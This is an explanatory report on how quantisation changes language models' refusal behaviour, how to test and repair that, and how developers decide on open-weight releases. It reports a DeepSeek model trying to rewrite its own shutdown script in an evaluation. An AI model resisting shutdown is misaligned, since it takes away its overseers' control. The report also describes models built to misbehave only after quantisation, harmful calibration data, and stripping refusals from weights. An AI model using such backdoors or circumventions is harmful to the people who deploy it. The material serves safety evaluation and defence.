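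General quality doesn't predict these changes either. MXFP4 gave Qwen the largest loss of predictive accuracy of any format in the main comparison, but lowered its forced-start rate by only 0.7 points. Adding half the real error to Llama reduced compliance by 5.8 points but raised average loss by only 0.005, equivalent to a 0.5% rise in perplexity, so a perplexity check would probably miss the change in compliance.

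The study carefully tests a few small models, but it has several limits. Six shuffled or random versions per model give only a rough idea of what other errors might do. The two settings use different prompts, which makes it harder to explain why Qwen changed in one and Llama in the other. Kaya was the only human labeller and labelled only the main forced-start test. For two of the three models, the judge's agreement with those labels fell below the study's own threshold. Kaya fixed the main tests in advance but kept the plan in a private repository. The study did not test FP8, MoE models or models trained to tolerate rounding.

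### The refusal direction can survive while behaviour changes

Researchers can look for refusal inside a model by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. At a given layer, they average the activation vectors for each group and subtract:

refusal direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

Removing this direction from a model's activations can suppress refusal, and adding it can make the model decline harmless requests. A prompt's projection measures how far its activation lies along the direction. A higher projection is normally associated with refusal.

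Kaya cites a 2025 study by Chhabra and Khalili, who found that the refusal directions before and after 8-bit or AWQ quantisation had a cosine similarity above 0.99 (an angle of about 8 degrees or less). Even when the direction barely changes, rounding can shift a prompt's activations along it, so a borderline prompt may get a different reply.

In Kaya's forced-start test, 4-bit rounding lowered Qwen2.5-3B's average projection by 0.80, which is consistent with its increase in harmful answers. Mirroring the errors raised the projection by 0.13. However, one random version lowered it by 0.66 and MXFP4 by 0.61, and neither clearly increased harmful answers. With jailbreak prompts and a free start, the main 4-bit version lowered it by 1.42 without a clear change in compliance.

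Llama-3.2-3B's projection rose by 0.13, again in the expected direction. But doubling the errors, which reduced its compliance most, lowered the projection by 0.33. The projection can therefore help describe what rounding does inside a model, but it is a poor substitute for testing the model's replies.

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of failure in quantised models, which helps explain how the refusal direction can survive. In the first, the model's computations keep their general pattern but lose precision as errors accumulate. In the second, which typically appears at 2 bits, important parts of the computation stop working. A refusal direction that stays in place while prompts shift along it fits the first kind better.

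### Measuring danger recognition before the reply

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, use a different internal measure to test whether a model distinguishes dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Their protocol, JADR, uses J-space, a set of internal directions linked to words that the model could produce later. It works in four steps:

1. Run a prompt through the model and stop before it generates a reply.
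2. At each layer, use a matrix estimated from other text to translate the activation into scores for possible words, and keep the 100 highest-scoring tokens.
3. Count how many belong to a fixed list of words about risk, illegality and refusal.
4. Compare the totals for dangerous prompts with those for harmless prompts that merely sound alarming.

The resulting score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt has a higher total than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 is perfect separation. A second score uses words associated with compliance. The test used 313 dangerous and 320 harmless prompts on six dense models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights.

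With 8-bit integer weights, SafetyAUC changed by no more than about 0.01 in any model. With 4-bit weights, it fell from 0.895 to 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B but hardly changed in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. In those two models, the compliance score rose by 0.048 and 0.038, meaning compliance words became relatively more common on dangerous prompts. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that increased compliance on dangerous prompts is the main vulnerability of quantised models.

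The models' answers don't support that conclusion. At 4 bits, the share of harmful answers stayed at 4.8% in Qwen3-4B, and fell from 6.7% to 5.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 20.4% to 18.8% in Qwen3-1.7B. The compliance score is also hard to interpret because polite refusals contain many of the same words. The study doesn't establish whether an internal change is an early sign of a problem that these prompts did not reveal.

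One of the six models, a version of Qwen3-4B that someone had edited to remove its refusals, provides a small test of the erasure explanation in reverse. Rounding it to 4 bits raised SafetyAUC from 0.59 to 0.68 and reduced harmful answers from 90.4% to 87.5%. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly erased the precise edit. But the change in answers amounts to only about nine of the 313 prompts, and the automatic check still found no refusals.

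### Refusal in feed-forward networks and experts

Which parts of a model produce refusal matters because conversions often round some parts and leave others in 16 bits. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) investigated this in *Localizing Safety Alignment* by copying weights from a safety-tuned model into a matching model without the same safety tuning. They used two pairs of dense models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and tested requests that the safety-tuned model refused and the other one answered.

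Copying the feed-forward (MLP) weights restored far more refusals than copying the attention weights. In the 7-billion-weight pair, copying the feed-forward weights restored 27 of 30 refusals on one test set, compared with 10 for attention. Across all six comparisons, it restored at least 2.7 times as many. Part of the difference may reflect size, since the feed-forward networks in these models contain several times as many weights as attention.

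When Zong and colleagues copied the feed-forward networks in groups of four layers, the middle layers mattered most: layers 8 to 11 were the best first choice in all six searches. Adding more groups sometimes reduced refusals, so the contributions of different layers do not add up. Copying all the feed-forward weights in the 7-billion-weight pair also caused 11 wrongful refusals on 30 harmless prompts, which suggests that the same weights affect both useful refusals and over-refusal.

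In an MoE model, most of the feed-forward networks are experts. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) measured how much of the refusal signal individual experts carry in gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE and Mixtral 8x7B by comparing the effect of a refusal direction taken from an entire layer with that of a direction taken from one expert. Averaged over the three models and three system-prompt settings, the single-expert direction reproduced 78% of the full effect when the researchers could choose from different layers, and 54% when they had to use the same layer and token position as the full direction.

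With the location fixed, the share averaged across system-prompt settings was 97% for OLMoE, 46% for gpt-oss-20b and 20% for Mixtral. OLMoE was already the least safe of the three, so its result may not represent models with stronger safety tuning. When the system prompt contained detailed safety instructions, the share fell to 16% for gpt-oss-20b and 1% for Mixtral. This suggests that refusals based on such instructions depend more on parts of the model outside the experts, probably including attention.

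How often the router selects an expert on harmful prompts is not a reliable guide to how much that expert matters for refusal. Some experts run more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but only in gpt-oss were these better than other experts at reproducing the refusal effect. An expert may help detect a harmful request without producing the refusal itself. Keeping only the experts most used on harmful prompts in higher precision could therefore leave out others that are important for refusal.

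Safety tuning can also work by changing the routing. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training all the weights of an MoE model can send harmful prompts to experts that already refuse, while leaving the experts that produce the unsafe answers largely unchanged. When they restored the original routing, the safety gains collapsed. Their experiments used OLMoE, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They also developed a method that trains the unsafe experts directly while holding the routing fixed, and its safety gains persisted in the same test.

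If a developer's safety tuning depends heavily on routing, rounding that changes the selected experts might weaken that tuning. This is an inference, because Liang and colleagues did not test quantisation. Restoring the original routing throughout the model is also a much more systematic change than the expert swaps that rounding causes.

### What this suggests for expert-only FP8 checkpoints

The FP8 conversion of Motif 3 rounded only the routed experts, which hold nearly all of the model's weights. If refusal in Motif 3 is concentrated in those experts, as it seems to be in OLMoE, the conversion rounded most of the weights that produce it. If refusal depends more on attention or the shared experts, the conversion left those weights unchanged. The studies of smaller models can't show which is true of Motif 3.

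Comparing rounding errors gives a rough idea of how much FP8 might change refusals. The typical error in the Motif FP8 conversion was 2.65% of the typical weight, compared with about 9.4% in Kaya's main 4-bit conversions. In Kaya's two models, refusals changed roughly in proportion to the error. If the same were true of a large MoE model, FP8 would have about 28% of the 4-bit effect, or about 3 points for a model as sensitive as Llama-3.2-3B and a little under 2 points for one like Qwen2.5-3B.

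These figures are extrapolated from 4-bit errors in small dense models to FP8 errors, which have a different pattern. The actual effect could be close to zero, or larger than estimated if changes in routing matter more than they seem to. Kaya's 8-bit baseline doesn't rule out a small effect, because it used evenly spaced values, whose errors should be about 0.6% of the typical weight, less than a quarter of those in the FP8 conversion.

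## How to test and repair a quantised model's safety behaviour

A refusal test should send the same prompts to the quantised model and the original, then count how many answers change from refusal to compliance and how many change the other way. It needs both harmful and harmless prompts, and people have to check the labels. Several methods can restore refusals lost through quantisation, but most of their published results come from dense models with 7 to 8 billion weights, usually quantised to 4 bits.

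### A paired test, step by step

This procedure largely follows Kaya's study of 4-bit copies.

1. Choose the prompts and the main comparison before looking at any results. Include plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Keep the prompts for trying out the set-up separate from those for the test. Kaya used 200 jailbreak prompts for the trial and another 400 for the test.
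2. Send every prompt to the original and the copy, with the same prompt template, software and reply limit. Always choose the most probable token. Run the copy with the attention-cache setting that its users will have.
3. Send the same prompts to a near-lossless 8-bit copy as a baseline.
4. Have a judge model label all the replies without knowing which version wrote them.
5. Count the changes in each direction, separately for harmful and harmless prompts.
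6. Have people label a sample of the replies, also without knowing the version.

The baseline shows how many labels change without any real effect. In Kaya's 8-bit tests, up to 10.1% did. If the copy being tested is in FP8, the baseline has to be closer to the original than FP8 is. An 8-bit integer conversion could work, since the one of Qwen3.8-27B followed the original more closely than the official FP8 copy did.

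Reordering the prompts can change the answers by changing which ones the server processes together in a batch. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested this with LLM.int8(), a method that rounds both weights and activations to 8-bit integers. In six models with fewer than 2 billion weights, regrouping the prompts changed 57 to 119% as many answers as the quantisation itself did. The effect disappeared when the activations stayed in 16 bits. It may also occur on servers that round activations to FP8, so a tester should keep the batches fixed, or run the quantised model twice with different batches to measure the effect.

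### McNemar's test on 400 prompts

Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts shows how to analyse the counts. The original complied with 180 prompts and the 4-bit copy with 139:

| | Copy complies | Copy does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original complies | 126 | 54 |
| Original does not comply | 13 | 207 |

The shift is (54 − 13) / 400, or 10.3 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the 67 prompts on which the versions differ. If rounding had no overall effect, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 is then

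*p* = 2 × Σ C(67, *i*) / 2⁶⁷, with *i* running from 0 to 13,

where C(67, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* prompts out of 67. This comes to about 0.00000045, or less than one in two million. Treating the answers as two unrelated samples of 400 would give a much weaker result, about 0.003, because it ignores the fact that the versions agreed on 333 prompts.

Testers should publish both counts as well as the shift. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusals in models that accept images, does this so that readers can recompute every test. Testers should also report results on harmless prompts, since Llama's lower compliance with harmful requests came with more refusals of harmless ones.

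### How many prompts a test needs

A statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that two versions behave alike, because the test may have been too small. Kaya called two versions equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lay within 5 percentage points of zero. With 400 prompts, 10% of labels changing and no net shift, that interval is about ±2.6 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 2,700 prompts. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many test items are needed to support a claim of "lossless" compression, and recommends reporting the share of changed answers alongside the average.

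FP8 safety tests need many prompts because the effects are small. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested FP8 weights and activations, which the audits in the earlier comparison did not cover. The three dense models they tested, Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, became slightly less safe on most measures. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a model should decline, attack success rose by 0.3 to 2.3 points. On harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic, the share of safe answers changed by between −2.4 and +0.5 points. If 10% of labels change, a test needs about 2,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift.

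### Checking the judge at each precision

If a judge's error rate differs between the original and the quantised copy, it can create a difference that isn't real. Equal error rates can make a real difference look smaller, but they can't create one. Suppose both versions refuse 80 of 100 requests, but the copy words its refusals differently. If a keyword detector recognises 76 of the original's refusals and 68 of the copy's, the measured refusal rate falls by 8 points even though the true rate hasn't changed.

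Abbas and colleagues found problems of this kind in eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. Their first keyword detector missed one model family's refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe, and missed other refusals that came after a long introduction. The corrected detector recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits. Using human labels to adjust for its errors reduced this to 3.6 points. Harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points, since a reply can fail to refuse without giving harmful help.

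Human annotators also disagree: the two in that study had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and had to reconcile their labels. Testers therefore need written rules for borderline replies. They can also save labelling time by choosing which replies people check. Kaya labelled every pair of replies to which the judge had given different labels, plus 25 random pairs from each group where its labels matched, and weighted the results to represent the full set.

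### The RTSI screen

Kadadekar proposes a quicker check, the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), for deciding which copies most need a full safety test. Models often begin their refusals with the same few phrases. In Kadadekar's audit, copies that lost refusals tended to use longer and more varied wording in the refusals that remained. RTSI measures four changes between the original and the copy:

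- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening;
- the number of different openings, relative to the number of refusals;
- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when the refusals are spread more evenly among them;
- the average length of a refusal.

Each change is scaled to a number *φᵢ* between 0 and 1, and the index is the weighted sum of these numbers, RTSI = Σ *wᵢφᵢ*. The weights *wᵢ* reflect how strongly each feature was associated with lost refusals in the audit. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk and 0.40 or more as high risk. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.43. The share of its most common opening had fallen by 34 percentage points, and its refusals had grown by 68 tokens on average.

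RTSI flagged all ten copies whose refusals had fallen sharply while quality stayed stable or nearly stable, and rated 23 of the 45 copies as low risk. But Kadadekar had fitted RTSI's weights to the same 45 copies. Even on new data, detecting ten out of ten would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

Kadadekar also left out one copy at a time, refitted the weights on the other 44, and got the same result. This is a better check, but the features and cut-offs were still chosen using the full data. Other copies of the same model also remained in the fit, so the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B could help identify the AWQ version. Proper validation would require models not used in the fitting. Kadadekar found no public data with the full refusals of several compressed versions of one model.

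RTSI measures drift in the wording of refusals, so it cannot assess a copy that refuses nothing. When Kadadekar tried the formula on a pair of unrelated models, one of which refused none of 100 requests, the score was 0, which nominally indicates low risk. Kadadekar treated this as missing data, but a careless user might accept the score. RTSI also requires replies to harmful prompts from both versions, so it mainly saves the work of judging them. Anyone who has those replies should also count the refusals.

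### Retraining the quantised copy

*Q-resafe* describes a repair that uses the original model's answers to retrain the copy:

1. Send the same prompts to the original and the copy, and mark the original's answer as the preferred one in each pair.
2. Score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with that weight) and ignoring the sign. Select the 60% with the highest scores.
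3. Train the copy to make the preferred answers more probable relative to its own, changing only the selected weights.
4. Round the changes to the copy's number format.

The main results are for Llama-2-7B quantised to 4 bits. The original model had an attack success rate of 0.3%. LLM-QAT is a form of quantisation-aware training, and QLoRA trains additional matrices on top of 4-bit weights.

| 4-bit copy made with | Attack success before repair | After Q-resafe | After the same kind of training on all weights |
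|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 1.6% (1.2 GPU hours) | 1.5% (9.6 GPU hours) |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 2.4% (1.2 GPU hours) | 2.4% (3.8 GPU hours) |

The repair removes nearly all of the loss with a modest amount of training time for a model of this size. Selecting fewer weights shortens training but makes the repair less effective. With 20% of the weights, training took half an hour and left attack success at 13.9%. The other model tested was Gemma-7B. These experiments measured attack success and general usefulness but not over-refusal, so part of the gain could come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

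### Keeping safety-critical weights in 16 bits

Al Hakim and colleagues' critical-weight protection involves no retraining. It calculates how sensitive the model's loss on safety examples is to each weight, and subtracts the same weight's sensitivity on general text. It adds a similar score for fairness, calculated from pairs of stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences. The 60% of weights with the highest totals stay in 16 bits, and AWQ rounds the rest to 4 bits.

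| Model | Measure | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Attack success, Do-Not-Answer | 5.4% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success, Do-Not-Answer | 6.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success, Do-Not-Answer | 3.2% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-7B | Safe answers in Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe answers in Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
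| Qwen2.5-7B | Safe answers in Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |

In Korean, the Llama copy with weights left unrounded gave safe answers more than four times as often as the original. This is hard to explain, because leaving weights unrounded should bring a copy closer to its original. The method evidently did something other than preserve the original behaviour, and a test on harmless Korean requests would show whether the model had simply begun to refuse more.

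The main drawback is size. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, more than FP8. A copy of Muse Spark Open made this way would take up about 1,140 GB, compared with 816 GB in FP8. Protecting only 20% of the weights would reduce the average to 6.4 bits. On Llama-3.1-8B, this setting still kept attack success on Do-Not-Answer at 4.8%, below the original model's rate, but lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test by 2.7 points.

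### Training the model to tolerate rounding

Quantisation-aware training doesn't automatically protect refusals, because it usually aims to preserve general quality. In *Q-resafe*, 4-bit LLM-QAT copies made with ten harmless examples had attack success rates of 16.9% for Llama-2-7B and 20.7% for Gemma-7B, compared with 0.3% and 9.2% for the originals. AWQ, which involves no retraining, had a similar rate on Llama, 17.4%. The extra training may itself have weakened refusals, so the figures don't isolate the effect of rounding. Low-precision training that includes safety examples, as gpt-oss's did, could give better results.

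Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, instead try to make refusals robust before anyone quantises the model. They first give it 100 steps of ordinary safety tuning, then identify the layers where noise or rounding weakens safety most. In the final stage, they add a small random change *v* to those layers, subtract the same change, and compare the loss *f* in the two cases. The update follows the estimated slope

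*g* = [*f*(*θ* + *βv*) − *f*(*θ* − *βv*)] / 2*β* × *v*,

where *θ* stands for the weights and *β* sets the size of the change. If the loss is 2.10 after adding the change and 2.14 after subtracting it, the weights move a little in the direction of the addition. Repeating this favours weights whose neighbours are also safe, so a later rounding error should do less harm.

The table shows attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, for Llama-3-8B:

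| Format | Before training | After safety tuning | After the robustness stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary safety tuning. The robustness stage added 2.3 points when both weights and activations were in 4 bits, but did not help on this measure when only the weights were. It added about two and a half minutes to 19 minutes of tuning and used a third of the memory. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen2-7B and got similar results.

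### Who could repair a very large model

Quantisation-aware training is the only one of these approaches that developers have already used on a very large scale, for example in Kimi K2 Thinking. Developers can include refusals in the training, but few others have the data and hardware to do so.

Q-resafe would also require a large cluster. It trains pairs of additional matrices with a rank (inner dimension) of 2,048. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in Llama-2-7B, the pair contains as many weights as the original, so it saves no memory. Training all of Muse Spark Open takes about 13 TB of memory. A smaller rank would need less, but the published results don't show whether it would work as well.

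A company that makes conversions could try critical-weight protection, since the method only has to calculate gradients once per example. In an MoE model, however, an expert that the router never selects on the safety examples gets no safety score, so the method might round it even if it matters for other harmful requests. Liu and colleagues' robustness stage needs little more memory than running the model, so a hosting company with the 16-bit weights could use it, but the safety tuning that produced most of their gain needs far more memory.

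If a conversion fails the test, individuals and small companies can still choose a different one. An operator can also repair a quantised attention cache without training, although researchers have so far tested the diagnosis only on much smaller models.

Testing takes much less computation than retraining. At the 36 tokens per second that Apple reports for Muse Spark Open on four linked machines, 2,000 replies of 128 tokens would take about two hours, plus the time to read the prompts. Reasoning models would take longer. Running the 16-bit original for comparison is harder. If developers published the original's label for each prompt, together with the judge and settings, users would only need to run their own copy.

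### Testing the actual copy and checking its origin

A malicious publisher can make a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once quantised. A good test result for the original therefore doesn't show that the quantised copy is safe. Anyone deploying a copy should test that exact file with the software and cache settings they will use. They should also find out who converted it, from which weights, and with what calibration text. In *Q-resafe*, the attack success rate of one 4-bit Llama-2-7B copy was 18.5% with harmless calibration examples and 77.4% with harmful ones.

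A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can confirm that a download matches the file its publisher listed, but not that the publisher made the file honestly. Someone with the original weights can also repeat the conversion or compare the quantised weights with the originals. With ordinary FP8 rounding, no weight should differ from the original by more than 1/28 of the largest weight in its block, so a larger difference means something else changed. Even a perfect match shows only where the copy came from, so a refusal test is still needed to find out how it behaves.

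## How developers decide whether to release weights

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer has to judge what other people could do with a copy they can modify. OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss to be dangerous and tested the result. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026 and released a later version with extra safety training in October. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking skills before release. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, and in December 2026 DeepSeek set out conditions under which it may do the same.

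### Why a safe hosted model may be unsafe to publish

Filters and account bans protect a hosted model, but only its refusals come with the downloaded weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* describes safeguards on open-weight models as "trivial to remove". The article also gives Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, as an example of a release that nobody could reverse. After its publication, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The official download eventually disappeared, but copies still circulate widely.

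DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation, to evaluate DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Concordia AI published the results on 25 November 2026, according to the Chinese news article *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). In one test, the model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the rate as 12% with the provider's filters and 40% without them, so testing only the hosted service would have greatly understated how often the model does this without filters.

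Even the 40% figure is for an unaltered model. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model or edit out its refusals, so the developer needs to know what the model could do after that, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. If two models both decline 97% of requests for help with cyberattacks, but only one could carry out a serious attack once its refusals were removed, releasing that one would be far riskier.

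### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety testing. Özcan and colleagues describe how the company fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks under controlled conditions, a method OpenAI called malicious fine-tuning. In biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. In cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve hacking challenges by writing and running code. It then compared these versions with other open-weight models and with its own closed model, o3.

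The modified versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. They may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not pose substantially more danger than models already available, and published the weights in August.

This is a demanding test because OpenAI's researchers have more skill and computing power than most people who might misuse the model. If they cannot make it dangerous, few others could at the time of release. But the weights stay available for years, and later users may have better training methods or connect the model to more powerful tools, so the result is only an estimate of the worst case in 2025.

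Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's standard is a "moving target" because it depends on which other models exist. Suppose every developer will publish a model up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available. Each release raises the limit for the next, so after ten releases the most dangerous model could be 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.6 times as dangerous as the first, although no developer has broken its own rule. Özcan and colleagues also criticise the lack of outside oversight. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

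Comparing a model with existing ones is still reasonable for a single release decision. If people can already download a more dangerous model, withholding a weaker one prevents little harm. The reasoning works less well for a model that is slightly more dangerous than those already available, because its release raises the baseline for other developers' comparisons. A fixed limit would avoid this problem, but developers would have to agree on how much danger is too much and how to measure it.

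### Meta's closed and open Muse models

Muse Spark was Meta's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said at the time that the company planned to open later versions. Meta also published a 158-page safety report on the model (Williams, 2026, *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*). The company released the weights of the small Muse Glimmer in August and those of Muse Spark Open in October, but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed.

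According to TechCentral.ie, Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology because of security and performance concerns. Commercial reasons probably matter too. The Decoder points out that Meta has to start recouping its enormous spending on infrastructure and staff, and it is easier to charge for a model that nobody else can host.

By waiting, Meta reduced how much Muse Spark Open added to what people could already download, because Moonshot had published the larger Kimi K3 in July. In Meta's own comparison, Kimi K3 scored 85 on one programming test and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Muse Spark Open did better on a test of choosing and using tools. Like OpenAI's decision, such a delay depends on a comparison with other models that changes over time. It makes a release safer relative to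 its competitors without making the model less capable.

The extra safety training mainly protects people who run Muse Spark Open as Meta published it. Someone who edits the weights can remove the added refusals along with the original ones. Meta says the model met its thresholds for the most severe risks. That is reassuring about deliberate misuse only if Meta also tested a version it had tried to make dangerous, as OpenAI did.

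### Removing dangerous abilities before release

A model is safer to publish if it never acquired a dangerous skill than if it has the skill but refuses to use it. Ding and Anderson report in a Business Standard article that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The changes followed a Chinese government proposal to restrict exports of AI with offensive cyber abilities. The security company CrowdStrike had also reported that hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

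Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, took a different precaution with GLM-5.3. Before publishing the weights in August, it carried out security reviews and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems. This gives defenders time to fix them before attackers can download the model, but it doesn't help with weaknesses the reviews missed or with organisations that are slow to act.

How long a reduction in ability lasts depends on how the developer achieved it. Training a model to decline hacking requests leaves the skill in place. Unlearning may only suppress it, since Zhang and colleagues found that rounding the weights to 4 bits could restore most of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. If a developer used unlearning to make an open-weight model safer, a user who quantised it just to get a smaller file might restore the dangerous knowledge by accident. The developer would need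 to test 4-bit copies before relying on unlearning.

Data filtering removes dangerous material before training, so the model doesn't learn it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch without text relevant to biological threats. The filtered models withstood far more retraining on the missing subject than models protected only after training, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool, so filtering protects less when the model can search the web.

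Filtering worked much less well for Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers had left out data on viruses that infect humans. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025) report that a short, inexpensive round of fine-tuning on related data restored the ability that the filter was meant to prevent. Even before fine-tuning, the model had some of the relevant knowledge, which the researchers recovered from its internal layers without teaching it anything new about the subject.

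Related data can make up for a gap in training data if it follows the same patterns as the missing material. This could be a problem for cyber skills too, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to repair or exploit it. A developer that wants a model to stay good at programming and defence cannot remove all of that knowledge. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training is a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect".

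The *Deep Ignorance* and Evo 2 results don't show how well the changes to Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would hold up. Finding out would require retraining the models on hacking tasks and comparing each with a version that had kept its cyber skills. A low score on a hacking test before retraining isn't enough, because the model may be refusing, or may need only a little training to recover the skill.

### Withholding the strongest models

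Ding and Anderson also report that Alibaba unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without releasing the weights. But the company did release a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Like Meta, Alibaba now keeps its most capable model on servers and offers smaller ones for download.

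DeepSeek has written down how it will make such decisions. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. In each of these areas, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
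|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, protective measures, tests without external filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No release unless the red-line analysis documents a safety margin |

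A red line is a level of risk the developer considers intolerable. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses the term this way and adds "yellow lines" as early warnings. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in a later version of the framework. The safety margin in the table is the distance between the remaining risk and the red line.

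DeepSeek rates each area separately, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still reach L3 if it is exceptionally good in one area, such as hacking. Hosting the model and publishing its weights require separate approvals. If the risk of publishing is too high, the company can delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

For each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. How well the protections work can differ greatly between hosted access and open weights. DeepSeek can add and update filters on its own servers, but for open weights it has to rely on measures that still work on other people's machines, so the tests before an open release leave out the external filters.

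The levels still depend on comparison with other models, which change over time. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is at L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If a competitor then publishes a model that scores 70, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and DeepSeek can publish it under the standard procedure, even though its abilities have not changed. The red lines could serve as a fixed limit, but red-line analysis is mandatory only from L2 upwards. DeepSeek partly addresses this by having evaluators record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as the risk it adds beyond existing models.

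Outsiders will also find it hard to check the most important judgements. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and doesn't commit to publishing its full safety-margin analysis for the strongest models. The teams that evaluate a model must be independent of those that manage its release, but both belong to DeepSeek. The ethics committee has at least seven members, and 程 reports that they come from DeepSeek's own management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams.

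The policy doesn't close any particular model, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). According to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, a Russian article that draws on retellings of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said in July 2026 that the company would open even its most powerful models. The new policy weakens that promise by making release depend on the result of the risk assessment.

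### How few releases come with safety results

In an October 2026 analysis, SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released in recent years. Safety results had been published for only 3.6% of them (about 31 models). The share may be higher among the most capable releases if the count includes many small variants of the same model, but most users would still have no results for the model they downloaded.

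Developers may test a model for safety without publishing the results. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, the publication Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation. Three months earlier, SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* had cited a person familiar with the matter who said the company tested its models internally for severe risks. The article also said that Chinese companies, unlike US ones, did not announce such findings. Users therefore could not tell whether a model had passed its tests, failed them or never been tested.

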